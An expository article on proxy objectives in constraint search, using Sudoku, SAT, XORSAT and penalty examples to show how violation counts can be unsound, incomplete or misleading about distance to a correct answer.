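# Proxy objectives that track correctness only in parts of a search space

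## What is a proxy objective in a search?

A proxy objective is a score that a search optimises in place of correctness. Programmers use proxies when correctness takes a lot of time or computation to check, or when a check would return only yes or no. A program that fills in a Sudoku grid may count broken rules, and a company that trains a language model to write software may count passed tests. Such a score is usually related to correctness, but the relation can hold in one part of the space of possible answers and fail in another.

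The *search space* is the set of all candidate answers that a search may visit. The *correct set* contains the candidates that meet the full requirement, whether or not anyone can check this quickly. In Sudoku, a candidate is a filled nine-by-nine grid. Some digits are given as clues, and the solver must fill the other cells so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box (27 units in all). Baker (2026), in *Signed p-adic Residual Encodings of Finite-Domain All-Different Systems*, works through a puzzle used in many tutorials, in which 30 of the 81 cells are clues. Each of the other 51 cells can hold any of nine digits, so the search space has 9^51 candidates, about 4.6 × 10^48, and the correct set contains one of them.

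### Constraints and violations

*Tractable Optimization Problems through Hypergraph-Based Structural Restrictions* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2012) defines a *constraint satisfaction problem* as a finite set of variables, a finite set of values and a finite set of constraints. In Sudoku, the variables are the cells. Each constraint is a rule that lists the combinations of values some of the variables may take together. A solution gives every variable a value and satisfies every constraint. The paper also covers problems that may have no solution, where the aim is to break as few constraints as possible.

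The *violation count* of a candidate is the number of constraints it breaks, and its best value is zero. *Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* (2026) counts the duplicate digits in each of the 27 units and adds them up. Baker counts pairs of cells instead. Any two cells that share a unit must differ, which gives 810 pairs, and one of his starting grids breaks 47 of them. His search program reports 56 for the same grid because nine of the clashing pairs share both a column and a box, and the program counts those twice. A grid with no clashes scores zero under either method, but any higher count depends partly on how violations are counted, which is one reason not to read it as a distance.

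The clues are constraints too. A program can count an altered clue as a violation, or it can simply never touch those cells.

The usual measure of the actual distance between two candidates is the *Hamming distance*, the number of variables on which they differ. In Sudoku, this is the number of cells with different digits. Ideally, a search would reduce the distance to the nearest correct candidate, but computing that distance requires already having the answer.

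Two other problems serve as test cases throughout this subject. *Satisfiability* (SAT) is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or", so it fails only when every item in it is false. The violation count is the number of clauses that fail.

In *XORSAT*, each constraint is an equation on the parity of a few bits. For example, x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1 holds when an odd number of the three bits equal 1. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, solves these systems in polynomial time. Yet *Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem* (2024) cites a suggestion that random XORSAT is the hardest of many random constraint problems for random-walk-type searches.

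### One step of local search

A *local search* starts from a complete candidate, usually a wrong one, and repairs it. In each step, the program changes a variable, recounts the violations, and keeps the change if the count has fallen. *Boosting MCSat Modulo Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic via Local Search* (Lipparini, Hader and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure in terms of a starting assignment, a cost function and a set of permitted moves. The search can stop when the cost reaches zero or when it reaches a *local minimum*, a candidate that no permitted move improves but that may be wrong.

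Baker's program uses a variant of this. It fills every row with each digit once, then picks a row with a clash and makes the swap there that lowers the count most. If no swap in the row lowers the count, it makes a random one. The table shows the first eight swaps on the tutorial puzzle. Baker gives the violation counts; the numbers of wrong cells come from applying his swaps to his starting grid and comparing each result with the puzzle's solution.

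| Swap | Row | Kind of swap | Violation count | Wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 56 | 42 |
| 1 | 5 | best | 53 | 42 |
| 2 | 6 | best | 49 | 42 |
| 3 | 2 | best | 45 | 41 |
| 4 | 4 | random | 47 | 40 |
| 5 | 7 | best | 40 | 38 |
| 6 | 4 | best | 38 | 39 |
| 7 | 2 | best | 36 | 37 |
| 8 | 1 | best | 35 | 36 |

Both columns fall over the whole stretch, so the count is clearly useful, but they agree less closely from one swap to the next. The first two swaps removed seven violations and corrected no cells. Swap 4, the random one, raised the count by two but happened to put a 4 in its correct place. Swap 6 took that 4 out again because doing so removed two violations. The program still solved the puzzle, after 227 swaps. Eight steps of one run show that such reversals occur on an ordinary puzzle, but not how common they are.

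A program can easily test whether a grid is right, but that test doesn't distinguish between wrong grids. From the starting grid there are 408 ways to change one cell (51 free cells, eight other digits for each), and all 408 fail the test, as the starting grid does. With only that test, the search would have no reason to prefer any of them. A count of violations separates them. *Techniques for Solving Sudoku Puzzles* (Chi and Lange, 2012) therefore sets the cost of a grid equal to its number of constraint violations, so the solutions are the grids with zero cost.

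Sudoku can be solved without a score. Backtracking fills in cells one at a time and backs up whenever a rule breaks, and in Chi and Lange's tests it solved all 412 puzzles. They compared it with simulated annealing, a local search on the violation count that sometimes accepts a worse grid, more often early in the run than late. Annealing solved every easy and medium puzzle and 97% of the hard ones, but only 3% of the 95 very hard benchmark puzzles. So for ordinary Sudoku, backtracking works better. Local search on a violation count is more useful for larger problems, where exhaustive methods run out of time. One example is the magic square, in which every row, column and main diagonal must have the same sum. Munera, Diaz and Abreu (2013) report in *Experimenting with X10 for Parallel Constraint-Based Local Search* that an exhaustive solver fails beyond 15 by 15, while local search easily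 manages 100 by 100.

### Completeness, soundness and guidance

A proxy is *complete* if every correct candidate gets the best score. It is *sound* if only correct candidates get the best score. It is *guiding* if a better score means that a correct candidate is nearer, at least in the region where the search currently is. (Constraint programmers also call a solver complete when it always finds a solution if one exists, which is a different matter.)

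For the Sudoku violation count, completeness and soundness are easy to establish. A grid with no clashes has nine different digits in every unit, so each unit contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Baker proves a general version: if a puzzle has a solution, the candidates with the lowest score are exactly the valid completions. This can fail when there is no solution. If three variables must all differ but only two values are available, every assignment breaks at least one constraint, so even the lowest-scoring assignment is wrong. The best value must therefore be defined as zero rather than as the lowest score found.

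That theorem does not show that a lower cost guides the search toward a solution, though people tend to assume it does. Lipparini and colleagues define their cost so that it is zero exactly when an assignment satisfies the formula. They then argue that a change which led to a smaller cost "got us closer to a solution", which does not follow from the definition. This may be a good bet for the integer arithmetic they work on, where the cost measures how far apart two numbers are, but swap 6 shows that it is not true in general.

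A simpler example is a two-variable formula from Baker's paper with two clauses: "z₁", and "not z₁, or z₂". Both clauses are satisfied only when both variables are true. Each of the other three assignments breaks exactly one clause, although false–false is two changes from the solution and the other two are one change away. A search that starts at false–false and accepts only changes that reduce the number of broken clauses will never move, because changing either variable still leaves one clause broken.

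Each of the three properties can fail while the other two hold. A hypothetical answer key helps show this for completeness and soundness. Suppose a puzzle has one solution, and a grid's score is the number of cells that differ from the key. This score is complete, sound and guiding.

Now suppose the printer omits a clue, and the puzzle has two solutions. This can happen when two rows and two columns cross in four empty cells spread over two boxes, and the cells can be filled with either 1 2 above 2 1 or 2 1 above 1 2. The key shows only one of these solutions. The other obeys every rule but scores 4, so the score is no longer complete. It is still sound, because the only grid that scores zero is correct. It also still gives guidance among grids that are nearer to the printed solution than to the other one, because every fall in the score there is a step towards a correct grid.

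A proxy objective is unsound if a wrong answer can get a perfect score. In a Sudoku puzzle with one solution, a program can score a grid by counting the cells that differ from the answer key. If a smudge covers one non-clue cell of the key, the program compares only the other 80 cells. The correct grid still scores zero, and any single-cell change that lowers the score still corrects a cell. But a grid that is wrong only in the smudged cell also scores zero. A count of rule violations that leaves out the boxes or the clues is also unsound, and it gives a score of zero to grids that are wrong in many more cells.

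The yes-or-no test is the simplest score that is complete and sound but gives no guidance. Baker describes a more instructive example, a graded score that looks as though it should help. He replaces the digits 1 to 9 with the powers of two from 1 to 256. Nine such numbers add up to 511 only if each occurs once, so a unit is right exactly when its sum is 511. Each unit's score is the "p-adic" size of the difference between its sum and 511, which depends on how many times a chosen prime divides that difference. With the prime 7, a unit contributes 0 if the difference is 0, 1 if 7 does not divide it, and 1/49 if 49 divides it but 343 does not. As long as the program keeps the clues in place, the total is zero exactly when the grid is correct.

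Away from zero, the grades are nearly meaningless. A unit with eight digits right and a 1 where the 9 should be has a shortfall of 255, which 7 does not divide, so it gets the worst possible grade. A unit that reads 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a shortfall of 490, or ten times 49, so it gets a better grade, 1/49. Baker ran a greedy search with 15 primes on 50 puzzles, and it solved none of them in 2,250 runs. Simulated annealing solved none in a further 750 runs. Using the ordinary violation count, both searches he tried solved all 18 puzzles in a separate sample. The arithmetic is better evidence than these two experiments, which used different puzzles and moves and so are not a controlled comparison.

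### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a score when someone starts to optimise it. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, given at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, the British economist Charles Goodhart suggested that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he later called this a "throwaway remark".

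The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the growth of audit in British higher education: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited Keith Hoskin and gave the upper-second-class degree as an example. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

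In a search, the worry is that selecting for the proxy may break its link to correctness. Among grids filled in at random, those with few violations may well tend to have few wrong cells. But a search seeks out grids with few violations, and the tendency may not hold among those. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists at least four mechanisms by which optimisation can break such a link. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies Strathern's wording to the training of AI systems, on the ground that the training objective is at best a proxy for the true goal.

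In that setting, a *verifier* is a program or model that scores answers from a search or from an AI system in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model produces answers, a verifier checks them against something definite, such as a stored result or software tests, and training makes answers that pass more likely. Verifiers can lack completeness or soundness, just as a Sudoku score can. Software tests may reject a correct program because it prints its result in an unexpected format, or accept a wrong one that fails only on untested inputs.

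## How can a perfect score go with a wrong answer?

A wrong answer can get a perfect score when the score leaves out part of the requirement. If the score is a violation count, a perfect score is zero, and the candidates that get it form the count's *zero set*. When the count covers only some of the rules, this set contains all the correct candidates but may also contain wrong ones. Such a count is a *partial check*, and a wrong candidate that passes it is a *false positive*.

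In Sudoku, one can work out exactly which grids still pass as a program checks more of the rules. The examples here use a 34-clue puzzle that *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for Solving Sudoku* (Perez and Marwala, 2008) prints with its only solution.

### Sums and products

The digits 1 to 9 add up to 45, so a program might test a finished Sudoku grid by checking that every row, column and box has this sum. A grid with a 5 in all 81 cells passes the test, even though it repeats digits.

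Perez and Marwala considered a score that used the product as well, which must be 362,880. They rejected it because a row of nine fives still adds up to 45, but that row fails the product test, since nine fives multiply to 1,953,125. Some wrong grids do pass both tests. One results from changing every 3 and every 5 in the solution to a 4, every 6 to a 5, and every 8 to a 9, all at the same time. The top row changes from 1 5 3 7 6 8 9 4 2 to 1 4 4 7 5 9 9 4 2. It still adds up to 45 and multiplies to 362,880, because 3, 5, 6 and 8 have the same sum (22) and the same product (720) as 4, 4, 5 and 9.

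Every unit of the solution contained each digit once, so every unit of the new grid contains 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 7, 9, 9 and passes. The new grid has no 3, 6 or 8, and 36 of its cells are wrong. Counting clashing pairs unit by unit gives 108.

Of the 24,310 ways to choose a unit's nine digits with repeats allowed, only one wrong choice passes both tests. The number 362,880 is divisible by 5 only once and by 7 only once, so a passing unit has exactly one 5 and one 7. The other seven digits must add up to 33 and multiply to 10,368, and only two choices do this: the correct 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and the wrong 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 9, 9. However, a single grid can have the wrong choice in all 27 units.

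The problem comes from using digits as labels, not from summing them, because the same sum test is sound with the powers of two that Baker uses instead.

### Rows, columns and boxes

Suppose the program drops the arithmetic and requires nine different digits in every row and column, but ignores the boxes. The grids that pass are the *Latin squares* of order 9. One of them has 1 to 9 in the top row, and each row below starts one digit later, so the second row reads 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 1. Every row and column is correct, but the top left box contains 1 2 3, 2 3 4 and 3 4 5.

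There are about 5.52 × 10^27 Latin squares of order 9. *Counting, Symmetries and Equivalence Classes of Sudoku Grids* (Pereira, 2026) counts about 6.67 × 10^21 valid Sudoku grids. So about one in 828,000 of these Latin squares is a valid Sudoku grid, which agrees with the fraction of 1.2 × 10^-6 in *Python for education* (2010).

Checking only the rows is a far weaker test. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a deliberately poor generator that fills each row independently, usually with the nine digits in random order. All nine rows are correct in 83.39% of its grids, yet its probability of producing a valid grid is 5.1 × 10^-29. These figures apply to grids drawn at random. A search does not draw its answers that way, so the share of false positives among them has to be measured.

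Some checks can be skipped safely. Demoen and Garcia de la Banda (2012), in *Redundant Sudoku Rules*, worked out which of the 27 unit checks a program can omit without letting a wrong grid through. Consider three boxes side by side, and suppose the three rows running through them are correct. Each row has one 7, so the strip has three 7s. If the left and middle boxes have one 7 each, the right box must have the third. The same goes for the other digits, so the right box needs no check. The argument also works for three boxes stacked vertically, with columns in place of rows. Applying it repeatedly shows that a Latin square, in which every row and column is correct, is a valid Sudoku grid if the four boxes in its top left corner are correct.

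A program can safely skip any one of the 27 checks. It can also skip certain sets of six, such as one row from each horizontal strip of boxes and one column from each vertical strip, but it can never safely skip seven. If sets that differ only by a symmetry of the grid count as one, 39 sets of six are safe to skip and 70 are not.

Skipping just two checks can let a wrong answer get a perfect score. Swapping the 5 and the 3 in the second and third cells of the example solution's top row leaves the row and the box with the same digits. All 34 clues also stay in place, because both cells were blank in the puzzle. But column 2 now has two 3s and column 3 has two 5s. A program that skips those two columns gives this grid a perfect score, even though it runs the other 25 checks and compares every clue. So the number of rules a program skips is a poor guide to whether its check is sound. A rule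 about a continuous quantity can have the same kind of gap if a program tests it only at selected points.

Two checks that are unsound separately can also be sound together. Suppose a Sudoku program checks that the digits in each row and column are all different, and that each box has the right sum and product. The first check ensures that the grid contains exactly nine 4s. A box that passes the second check has one 4 if it is correct and three if it is not. Every box therefore has at least one 4, and because there are only nine 4s for nine boxes, each box has exactly one and the grid is valid.

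Redundant checks don't change which grids a program accepts, but they can help a search reach those grids much faster. Demoen and Garcia de la Banda found that all the solvers they tried ran about 2,000 times slower with a minimal set of rules.

### The clues

If all 27 units are correct, the program has a valid Sudoku grid, but that grid may not solve the given puzzle. All 6.67 × 10^21 valid grids get a perfect score, and only one of them solves the example puzzle.

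A scoring rule can easily leave out the clues by accident. *Lyria* (2025) describes a system that combines language models with a *genetic algorithm*, a search that keeps many candidates and makes new ones by combining and altering the better-scoring ones. The paper includes a prompt that tells a language model how to score a Sudoku grid. The grid must have the right format, with no unfilled cells, and each digit must appear exactly once in every row, column and box. The score is based on the numbers of correct rows, columns and boxes, and 100 means that the grid is correct. Neither condition mentions the clues, so the solution to a different puzzle would score 100 unless the language model compares the clues anyway or another part of the system protects them.

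A score can safely leave out a rule if the search has no way to break it. *Genetic Transfer or Population Diversification?* (2016) scores a grid by counting the different digits in each column and box, with a maximum of 162, and includes no term for rows or clues. The starting grids already have correct rows and the right clues, the step that combines two grids preserves both, and a mutation only swaps two non-clue cells in the same row. A score of 162 therefore means a correct answer for any grid this search can reach. If the mutation instead wrote a random digit into a random cell, a wrong grid could also score 162, so it makes sense to call a score sound only for a given search space.

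Once the program checks the clues as well as the 27 units, the score is sound. The clue check also rejects the earlier grid with no 3, 6 or 8, even without a test for repeated digits. If two digits, say 3 and 6, were both missing from a puzzle's clues, swapping every 3 with every 6 in its solution would give a second valid solution. A puzzle with only one solution must therefore have at least eight different digits among its clues. These include at least two of the digits 3, 6 and 8, and the grid is wrong in every cell where one of them is a clue. In the example puzzle, the grid contradicts 16 of the 34 clues.

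This argument applies only to grids that are missing several digits entirely. It does not show that checking sums, products and clues is sound in general, because a wrong grid might use the faulty set of nine digits in some units and the correct set in others.

A program also can't safely check only some of the clues. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (2012) shows that no 16-clue puzzle has only one solution. So if a 17-clue puzzle has only one solution, a program that skips any one clue will accept at least one wrong grid.

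The proof uses *unavoidable sets*, groups of cells in a solved grid whose digits can be rearranged without breaking any rule. The first three rows of one grid in the paper are 123456789, 456789123 and 789123456. In columns 1, 4 and 7, these rows contain only the digits 1, 4 and 7, which can be validly arranged in twelve ways. A clue in one of these nine cells still leaves four arrangements, so the puzzle needs at least two clues there. The grid divides into nine such groups, so any puzzle with this solution needs at least 18 clues. Even with 18, the puzzle may have more than one solution if the clues are in the wrong places.

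### Blank cells

A program that scores a Sudoku grid by counting repeated digits ignores blank cells, so an empty grid gets a perfect score of zero. The printed puzzle also scores zero before any blanks are filled in. If a search may erase digits, it can get a perfect score from any wrong grid by erasing digits until none repeat in a row, column or box.

An answer with blank cells does not count as a solution under the definition from Gottlob and colleagues, but a program has to enforce this. It can require every cell to be filled, or it can count missing digits as well as repeated ones, as Perez and Marwala do. Counting missing digits gives the empty grid a score of 243, because all nine digits are missing from each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

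Backtracking, however, depends on unfinished grids scoring zero. That score means only that no rule has been broken yet, not that the grid has a valid completion. For example, suppose an otherwise empty grid has 1 to 8 in the first eight cells of the top row and a 9 directly below the ninth cell. No digit repeats, so the violation count is zero, but the grid has no completion because the ninth cell cannot take any digit.

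### Local consistency without a solution

A solver can find that dead end by checking which digits each blank cell can still take. It misses other dead ends even when it checks cells in pairs. Suppose three blank cells in the same box can each take only a 4 or a 7. Any two of them can be filled, with a 4 in one and a 7 in the other, but there is no way to fill all three.

This is the same problem as colouring the corners of a triangle with two colours so that no edge joins two corners of the same colour. Whichever colour one corner has, each neighbour still has a colour available. The constraints are *locally consistent*, meaning here that any two edges can be satisfied together. They are not *globally consistent*, which would require every remaining value to be part of some full solution. If a program scored the problem by counting values that leave a neighbour with no option, the score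 would be zero even though no correct colouring exists. Counting the violated edges in a full colouring avoids this problem because that count never reaches zero.

Gottlob and colleagues give a condition under which a local check can be trusted. If the constraints are *acyclic*, meaning roughly that they connect in the form of a tree, then consistency between every pair of constraints guarantees global consistency. For example, suppose three corners in a line must be coloured with two colours so that neighbours differ. Once the first has a colour, the second can take the other, and the third has to differ only from the second. In a triangle, the third corner must differ from both of the others, which have already used both colours, so no colour is left for it.

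For problems with cycles, one can put the variables into overlapping groups that form a tree, list every allowed combination of values within each group, and check neighbouring groups against each other. This is enough to tell whether a solution exists, but the lists can be long. With d possible values, a group of k + 1 variables starts with d^(k+1) combinations. The triangle needs one group of three corners, and all eight of its colourings fail. In Sudoku, the nine cells of a unit all constrain one another, so at least one group has to contain all nine. If those cells are blank, that group's list starts with 9^9 combinations, about 387 million, and the full grid requires even larger groups.

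### Penalties that are too small

Many searches have to maximise or minimise something while obeying rules. The usual approach is to combine both in one score, with a penalty for each broken rule. If breaking a rule gains more than the penalty takes away, the best-scoring candidate will break it.

An *independent set* in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. In a triangle, the largest independent set has one vertex. A search can look for it by scoring each choice of vertices as the number chosen, minus λ times the number of edges inside the choice:

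| Vertices chosen | Edges inside | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |

With λ = 0.5, choosing two or all three vertices scores 1.5, while the correct answer scores only 1, so a perfect optimiser would always return a wrong answer. Choosing two vertices scores 2 − λ, which is greater than 1 whenever λ is below 1. At λ = 1, choosing two vertices ties with choosing one, so the search may or may not return a correct answer. Above 1, only the single vertices get the best score.

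For every graph, a λ above 1 is enough to ensure that the best score goes to a largest independent set. If a choice has an edge inside it, removing one end of that edge lowers the number of vertices by one and the penalty by at least λ, so the score rises. No choice with an edge inside it can therefore have the best score. Independent sets have no penalty, so the largest ones score highest.

A penalty is *exact* if, at some finite weight, the best-scoring candidates are the same as the best candidates that obey the rules. The proof for independent sets suggests a general way to find such a weight. We can show that any rule-breaking candidate can be repaired step by step, then find the most that a step can worsen the original objective for each unit of violation it removes. Any weight above that figure is enough.

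Baker uses this kind of argument for Sudoku clues. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 other cells, so restoring an altered clue creates at most 20 new clashing pairs. If each clash adds a penalty of 1 and each altered clue adds more than 20, restoring a clue always improves the score. For a puzzle that has a solution, any positive penalty for altered clues works, since the solution has no clashes and no altered clues. The size of the penalty matters when the clues contradict each other, as when a misprint puts two 5s in the same row. With a penalty of 0.5 per altered clue, the search may get its best score by changing one of the 5s and solving a different puzzle. With a penalty of 21, it keeps both 5s and returns a grid with as few clashes as possible.

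Some penalties are not exact at any finite weight. Suppose a number x must be 0, but the rest of the score is a cost of (x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. If the penalty is λx², the total cost is lowest at x = 1/(1 + λ). A weight of 99 gives x = 0.01, and larger weights bring x closer to 0 without reaching it. If the penalty is λ|x| instead, the total cost is lowest at exactly 0 for every λ of 2 or more.

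Raising the weight on a penalty can make the answer worse. Baker considers a variable t that may be 0 or 1, with a penalty of λ(t² + (t − 1)²), where λ is the weight and the rest is the sum of the squared distances from the two permitted values. The penalty is lowest at t = 1/2, which is not permitted, and increasing λ makes the score favor that value more strongly.

One can also avoid choosing a weight by adding a rule. *Heuristic Optimization for Automated Distribution System Planning in Network Integration Studies* (Scheidler, Thurner and Braun, 2017) describes a program that plans repairs to electricity networks. In its introductory example, new solar plants push the voltage at several load points above the permitted limit, and the program looks for the cheapest combination of replaced lines and opened switches that fixes this. Some combinations of open switches would disconnect load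 points from the network, and the voltage at those points could then no longer be too high, so the program needs a separate rule that no load point may lose its supply.

Scheidler and colleagues rank the rules in order of importance. A plan that leaves any load point without power ranks below every plan that supplies them all. Forbidden loops in the network come next, then overloaded transformers, overloaded lines and voltage violations. The program compares plans on cost only if they break none of these rules. This ranking works like a penalty too large for any saving to outweigh, but only for the rules on the list. If a planner forgets to list a requirement, the program still compares plans that break it on cost, as though they were valid.

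## Is a nearly perfect score close to a correct answer?

A candidate that breaks only one or two constraints can still differ from every correct answer in most of its variables, even when the violation count is sound, meaning that only correct candidates score zero. A *near-solution* is a candidate that breaks few constraints, however far it is from a correct one.

### A chain of equations

Suppose n variables can each be 0 or 1. The first constraint is x₁ = 1, and the others require each variable to equal the next: x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and so on. The only solution sets every variable to 1. Setting every variable to 0 breaks only the first constraint, but that assignment is n changes away from the solution. Changing one variable in the middle of the solution to 0 breaks two constraints, because that variable now differs from both its neighbours, even though the assignment is only one change away.

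An assignment that breaks exactly one constraint has ones up to some point and zeros from there on, so there are n such assignments, at distances from 1 to n. An assignment that breaks exactly two has ones, then zeros, then ones again, though the first run of ones may be empty. With 100 variables, the average distance from the solution is 50.5 for assignments with one violation, about 33.7 for two, 50.5 for three and 40.4 for four. Someone who knew only the number of violations would therefore get closer to the solution, on average, by picking an assignment with two violations than by picking one with a single violation.

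The number of broken constraints puts a lower limit, often a weak one, on how far an assignment is from the solution, but it puts no useful upper limit on that distance. Each variable in the chain appears in at most two constraints, so changing k variables in the solution can break at most 2k constraints. An assignment that breaks 20 constraints must therefore differ from the solution in at least ten variables. In Sudoku, changing one cell creates at most 20 clashing pairs, so Baker's starting grid, with 47 clashing pairs, must have at least three wrong cells, though it actually has 42.

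Sudoku, too, has grids that are almost consistent with the puzzle but far from its solution. In any 17-clue puzzle with one solution, the two digits that appear least often among the clues account for at most three clues together, because otherwise the puzzle would have at least 18. If these two digits are swapped throughout the solution, every row, column and box still contains each digit once, and the grid contradicts at most three clues, but 18 cells are wrong.

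A search that never changes the clues can't reach that grid, but it can reach one nearly as bad. Putting a clue back creates at most three clashing pairs, one each in its row, column and box. The resulting grid has at most nine clashing pairs and at least 15 wrong cells. Changing three well-separated cells of the solution can also produce nine clashing pairs, but that grid has only three wrong cells.

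### Two ways to count repeated digits

Some solvers allow a search to break a rule at a cost, which makes the rule a *soft constraint*. The programmer then has to decide how badly a candidate breaks it. For a rule that all variables must differ, one measure is the number of equal pairs, and another is the smallest number of variables that would have to change. The two can disagree about which of two Sudoku rows is better:

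| Row | Equal pairs | Cells to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 | 4 | 4 |

A search that counts pairs prefers the second row, and a search that counts changes prefers the first.

For one row with no clues, the number of cells to change is exactly the Hamming distance to the nearest valid row. But the sum of these counts over all 27 rows, columns and boxes need not equal the distance to a valid grid, because a change that repairs a row may damage a column. In the 17-clue example, after the program restores the clues, at most nine of these units contain a repeated digit and each needs only one change, so the total is at most nine even though at least 15 cells are wrong.

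### Deleting one constraint

The chain is an example of a more general effect, which *Stability Dichotomies for Boolean Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Wang and Yoshida, 2026) describes in terms of deleted constraints. The paper starts with a problem that has no solution but gains one if we delete any single constraint. Adding xₙ = 0 to the chain produces such a problem. If we delete xₙ = 0, the solution is all ones, and if we delete x₁ = 1 instead, the solution is all zeros.

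We can see how far apart two such solutions must be from a graph that has a node for each variable and each constraint, and an edge between each constraint and every variable it contains. Wang and Yoshida prove that if x solves the problem without constraint c, and y solves it without constraint d, then the graph has a path from c to d on which x and y differ at every variable.

The proof is by contradiction. If there were no such path, we could start at c and mark everything reachable through variables on which x and y differ. We could then build a new assignment that takes y's values on the marked variables and x's values elsewhere. On each constraint's variables, the new assignment would match either x or y completely. It would satisfy c because y does, d because x does, and all the other constraints too, so it would solve the original problem, which has no solution.

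Variables and constraints alternate along the path, so x and y differ on at least half as many variables as there are steps between c and d. Permanently deleting d leaves a problem that has a solution, and x breaks only one of its constraints but is at least that far from every solution. For the chain, the two end constraints are 2n steps apart, so the theorem gives a distance of at least n, which is the true distance.

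Wang and Yoshida also work out which kinds of constraint on 0/1 variables have this problem. For some kinds, a limited number of variables is always enough to show why a problem has no solution. These kinds have an algorithm for which deleting a random constraint changes only a bounded number of variables in the answer on average. For every other kind, there are arbitrarily large problems on which any algorithm that always finds a solution must change a fixed fraction of the variables on average.

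Colouring a graph with two colours belongs to the unstable group. Like the triangle, every ring with an odd number of vertices has no valid colouring until one of its edges is deleted. Such a ring can be any length, so no fixed number of vertices is always enough to show the contradiction. Allowing a small fraction of broken constraints largely removes the instability for two-colouring, since some algorithms then recolour only on the order of log n vertices on average. It doesn't remove the instability for parity equations. These are worst-case results, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary problem behaves this way.

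### Parity equations with a known solution

Measuring the distance from a near-solution to a correct answer requires knowing the correct answer. In *SailSearch* (IBM Research, 2026), Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues choose the solution first and build the problem around it, which is called planting a solution. Their problems are XORSAT systems with as many equations as variables. Each equation contains three variables, each variable appears in three equations, and the equations are independent, so the planted solution is the only one.

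Changing one variable of the solution breaks three equations. Fixing one of them requires changing another of its variables, which breaks two more equations. These changes spread outwards and can't cancel each other within a few steps, because the graph of variables and equations has no cycle shorter than 12 steps. An assignment that breaks only two equations therefore differs from the solution in many variables, and the effects of those differences cancel in every other equation.

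Because the equations are independent, each possible set of broken equations corresponds to exactly one assignment, so Verma and colleagues could compute the distance for every pair of equations in each of their nine benchmark problems. They also turned each problem into a graph and ran general-purpose solvers on it. The table shows the results, with the last column rounded to a power of ten.

| Variables | Smallest distance with two broken equations | Best solver's shortfall | Assignments that break as many equations as the shortfall |
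|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 86 | 1 | 10² |
| 339 | 122 | 3 | 10⁷ |
| 438 | 164 | 5 | 10¹¹ |
| 540 | 212 | 7 | 10¹⁵ |
| 639 | 256 | 9 | 10²⁰ |
| 738 | 286 | 9 | 10²⁰ |
| 840 | 342 | 12 | 10²⁶ |
| 939 | 392 | 15 | 10³² |
| 999 | 404 | 15 | 10³³ |

In the largest problem, changing one variable in the solution breaks three equations, but every assignment that breaks exactly two differs from the solution on at least 404 variables. Across the nine problems, the nearest assignment that breaks exactly two equations differs from the solution on 36% to 42% of the variables. The average distance over all pairs is within one variable of half the variables, about what guessing every variable at random would give.

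In the graph version, the solver must find a largest independent set. Each equation becomes a group of four vertices, one for each way to satisfy it, with edges between all four. An edge also connects two vertices in different groups if they give a shared variable different values. The solver can pick at most one vertex per group, and it can pick one from every group only by finding the planted solution. An assignment that breaks t equations corresponds to an independent set with t fewer vertices than the largest one.

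Verma and colleagues tried 13 solver configurations, including local search and integer programming, in 154 runs of eight hours each, and no run found the optimum. On the largest graph, the best run found 984 of 999 vertices, or 98.5%. Extending the time limit from two hours to eight improved the best result on only three of the nine graphs, and by at most two vertices.

Verma and colleagues compared these answers with the planted solution by reading off the variable values that the chosen vertices implied. They left out the variables that received conflicting values, about 2% of the total. They had final answers for 103 of the 110 runs on the seven largest graphs. On each graph, the median answer disagreed with the planted solution on about half of the remaining variables, and the best of the 103 answers disagreed on about 44%.

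A random assignment would also be wrong on about half the variables, but it would satisfy only about half the equations. The solvers therefore scored far better than random guessing without getting much closer to the solution. Starting from the solution, changing five variables that share no equation breaks exactly 15 equations, so some of the 10³³ assignments with that score are only five changes away, but they can't be distinguished from the rest by score.

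A program given only the graph file recovered the equations behind the graph and solved each of the nine problems by Gaussian elimination in under 0.08 seconds. The failure is specific to methods that don't use this algebraic structure.

Verma and colleagues also designed the graphs to resist general-purpose solvers, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary problems. Smaller graphs from the same family were easier. Within 30 minutes, 19 of 22 runs reached the optimum on graphs with 156 vertices, and 6 of 22 reached it on graphs with 552 vertices. The distance calculation is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which solvers they chose.

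### Small violations in Market Split

In one case from the same paper, a low violation led a research project to use its computing time badly. *Market Split* is the problem of solving several equations with whole-number coefficients in 0/1 variables. In the benchmark, each equation's target is half the sum of its coefficients, rounded down, so setting every variable to ½ satisfies every equation to within one half. But this point is equally far from all 0/1 assignments, right or wrong, so it gives almost no help in deciding which variables should be 1.

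Verma and colleagues' program lists whole-number solutions to the equations and looks for one that contains only zeros and ones. It can describe these solutions using different *lattice bases*, which are like different coordinate systems for the same set of points. On a 90-variable problem with a known solution, the search took 2¹² (about 4,000) times as much work with the median basis as with the best one.

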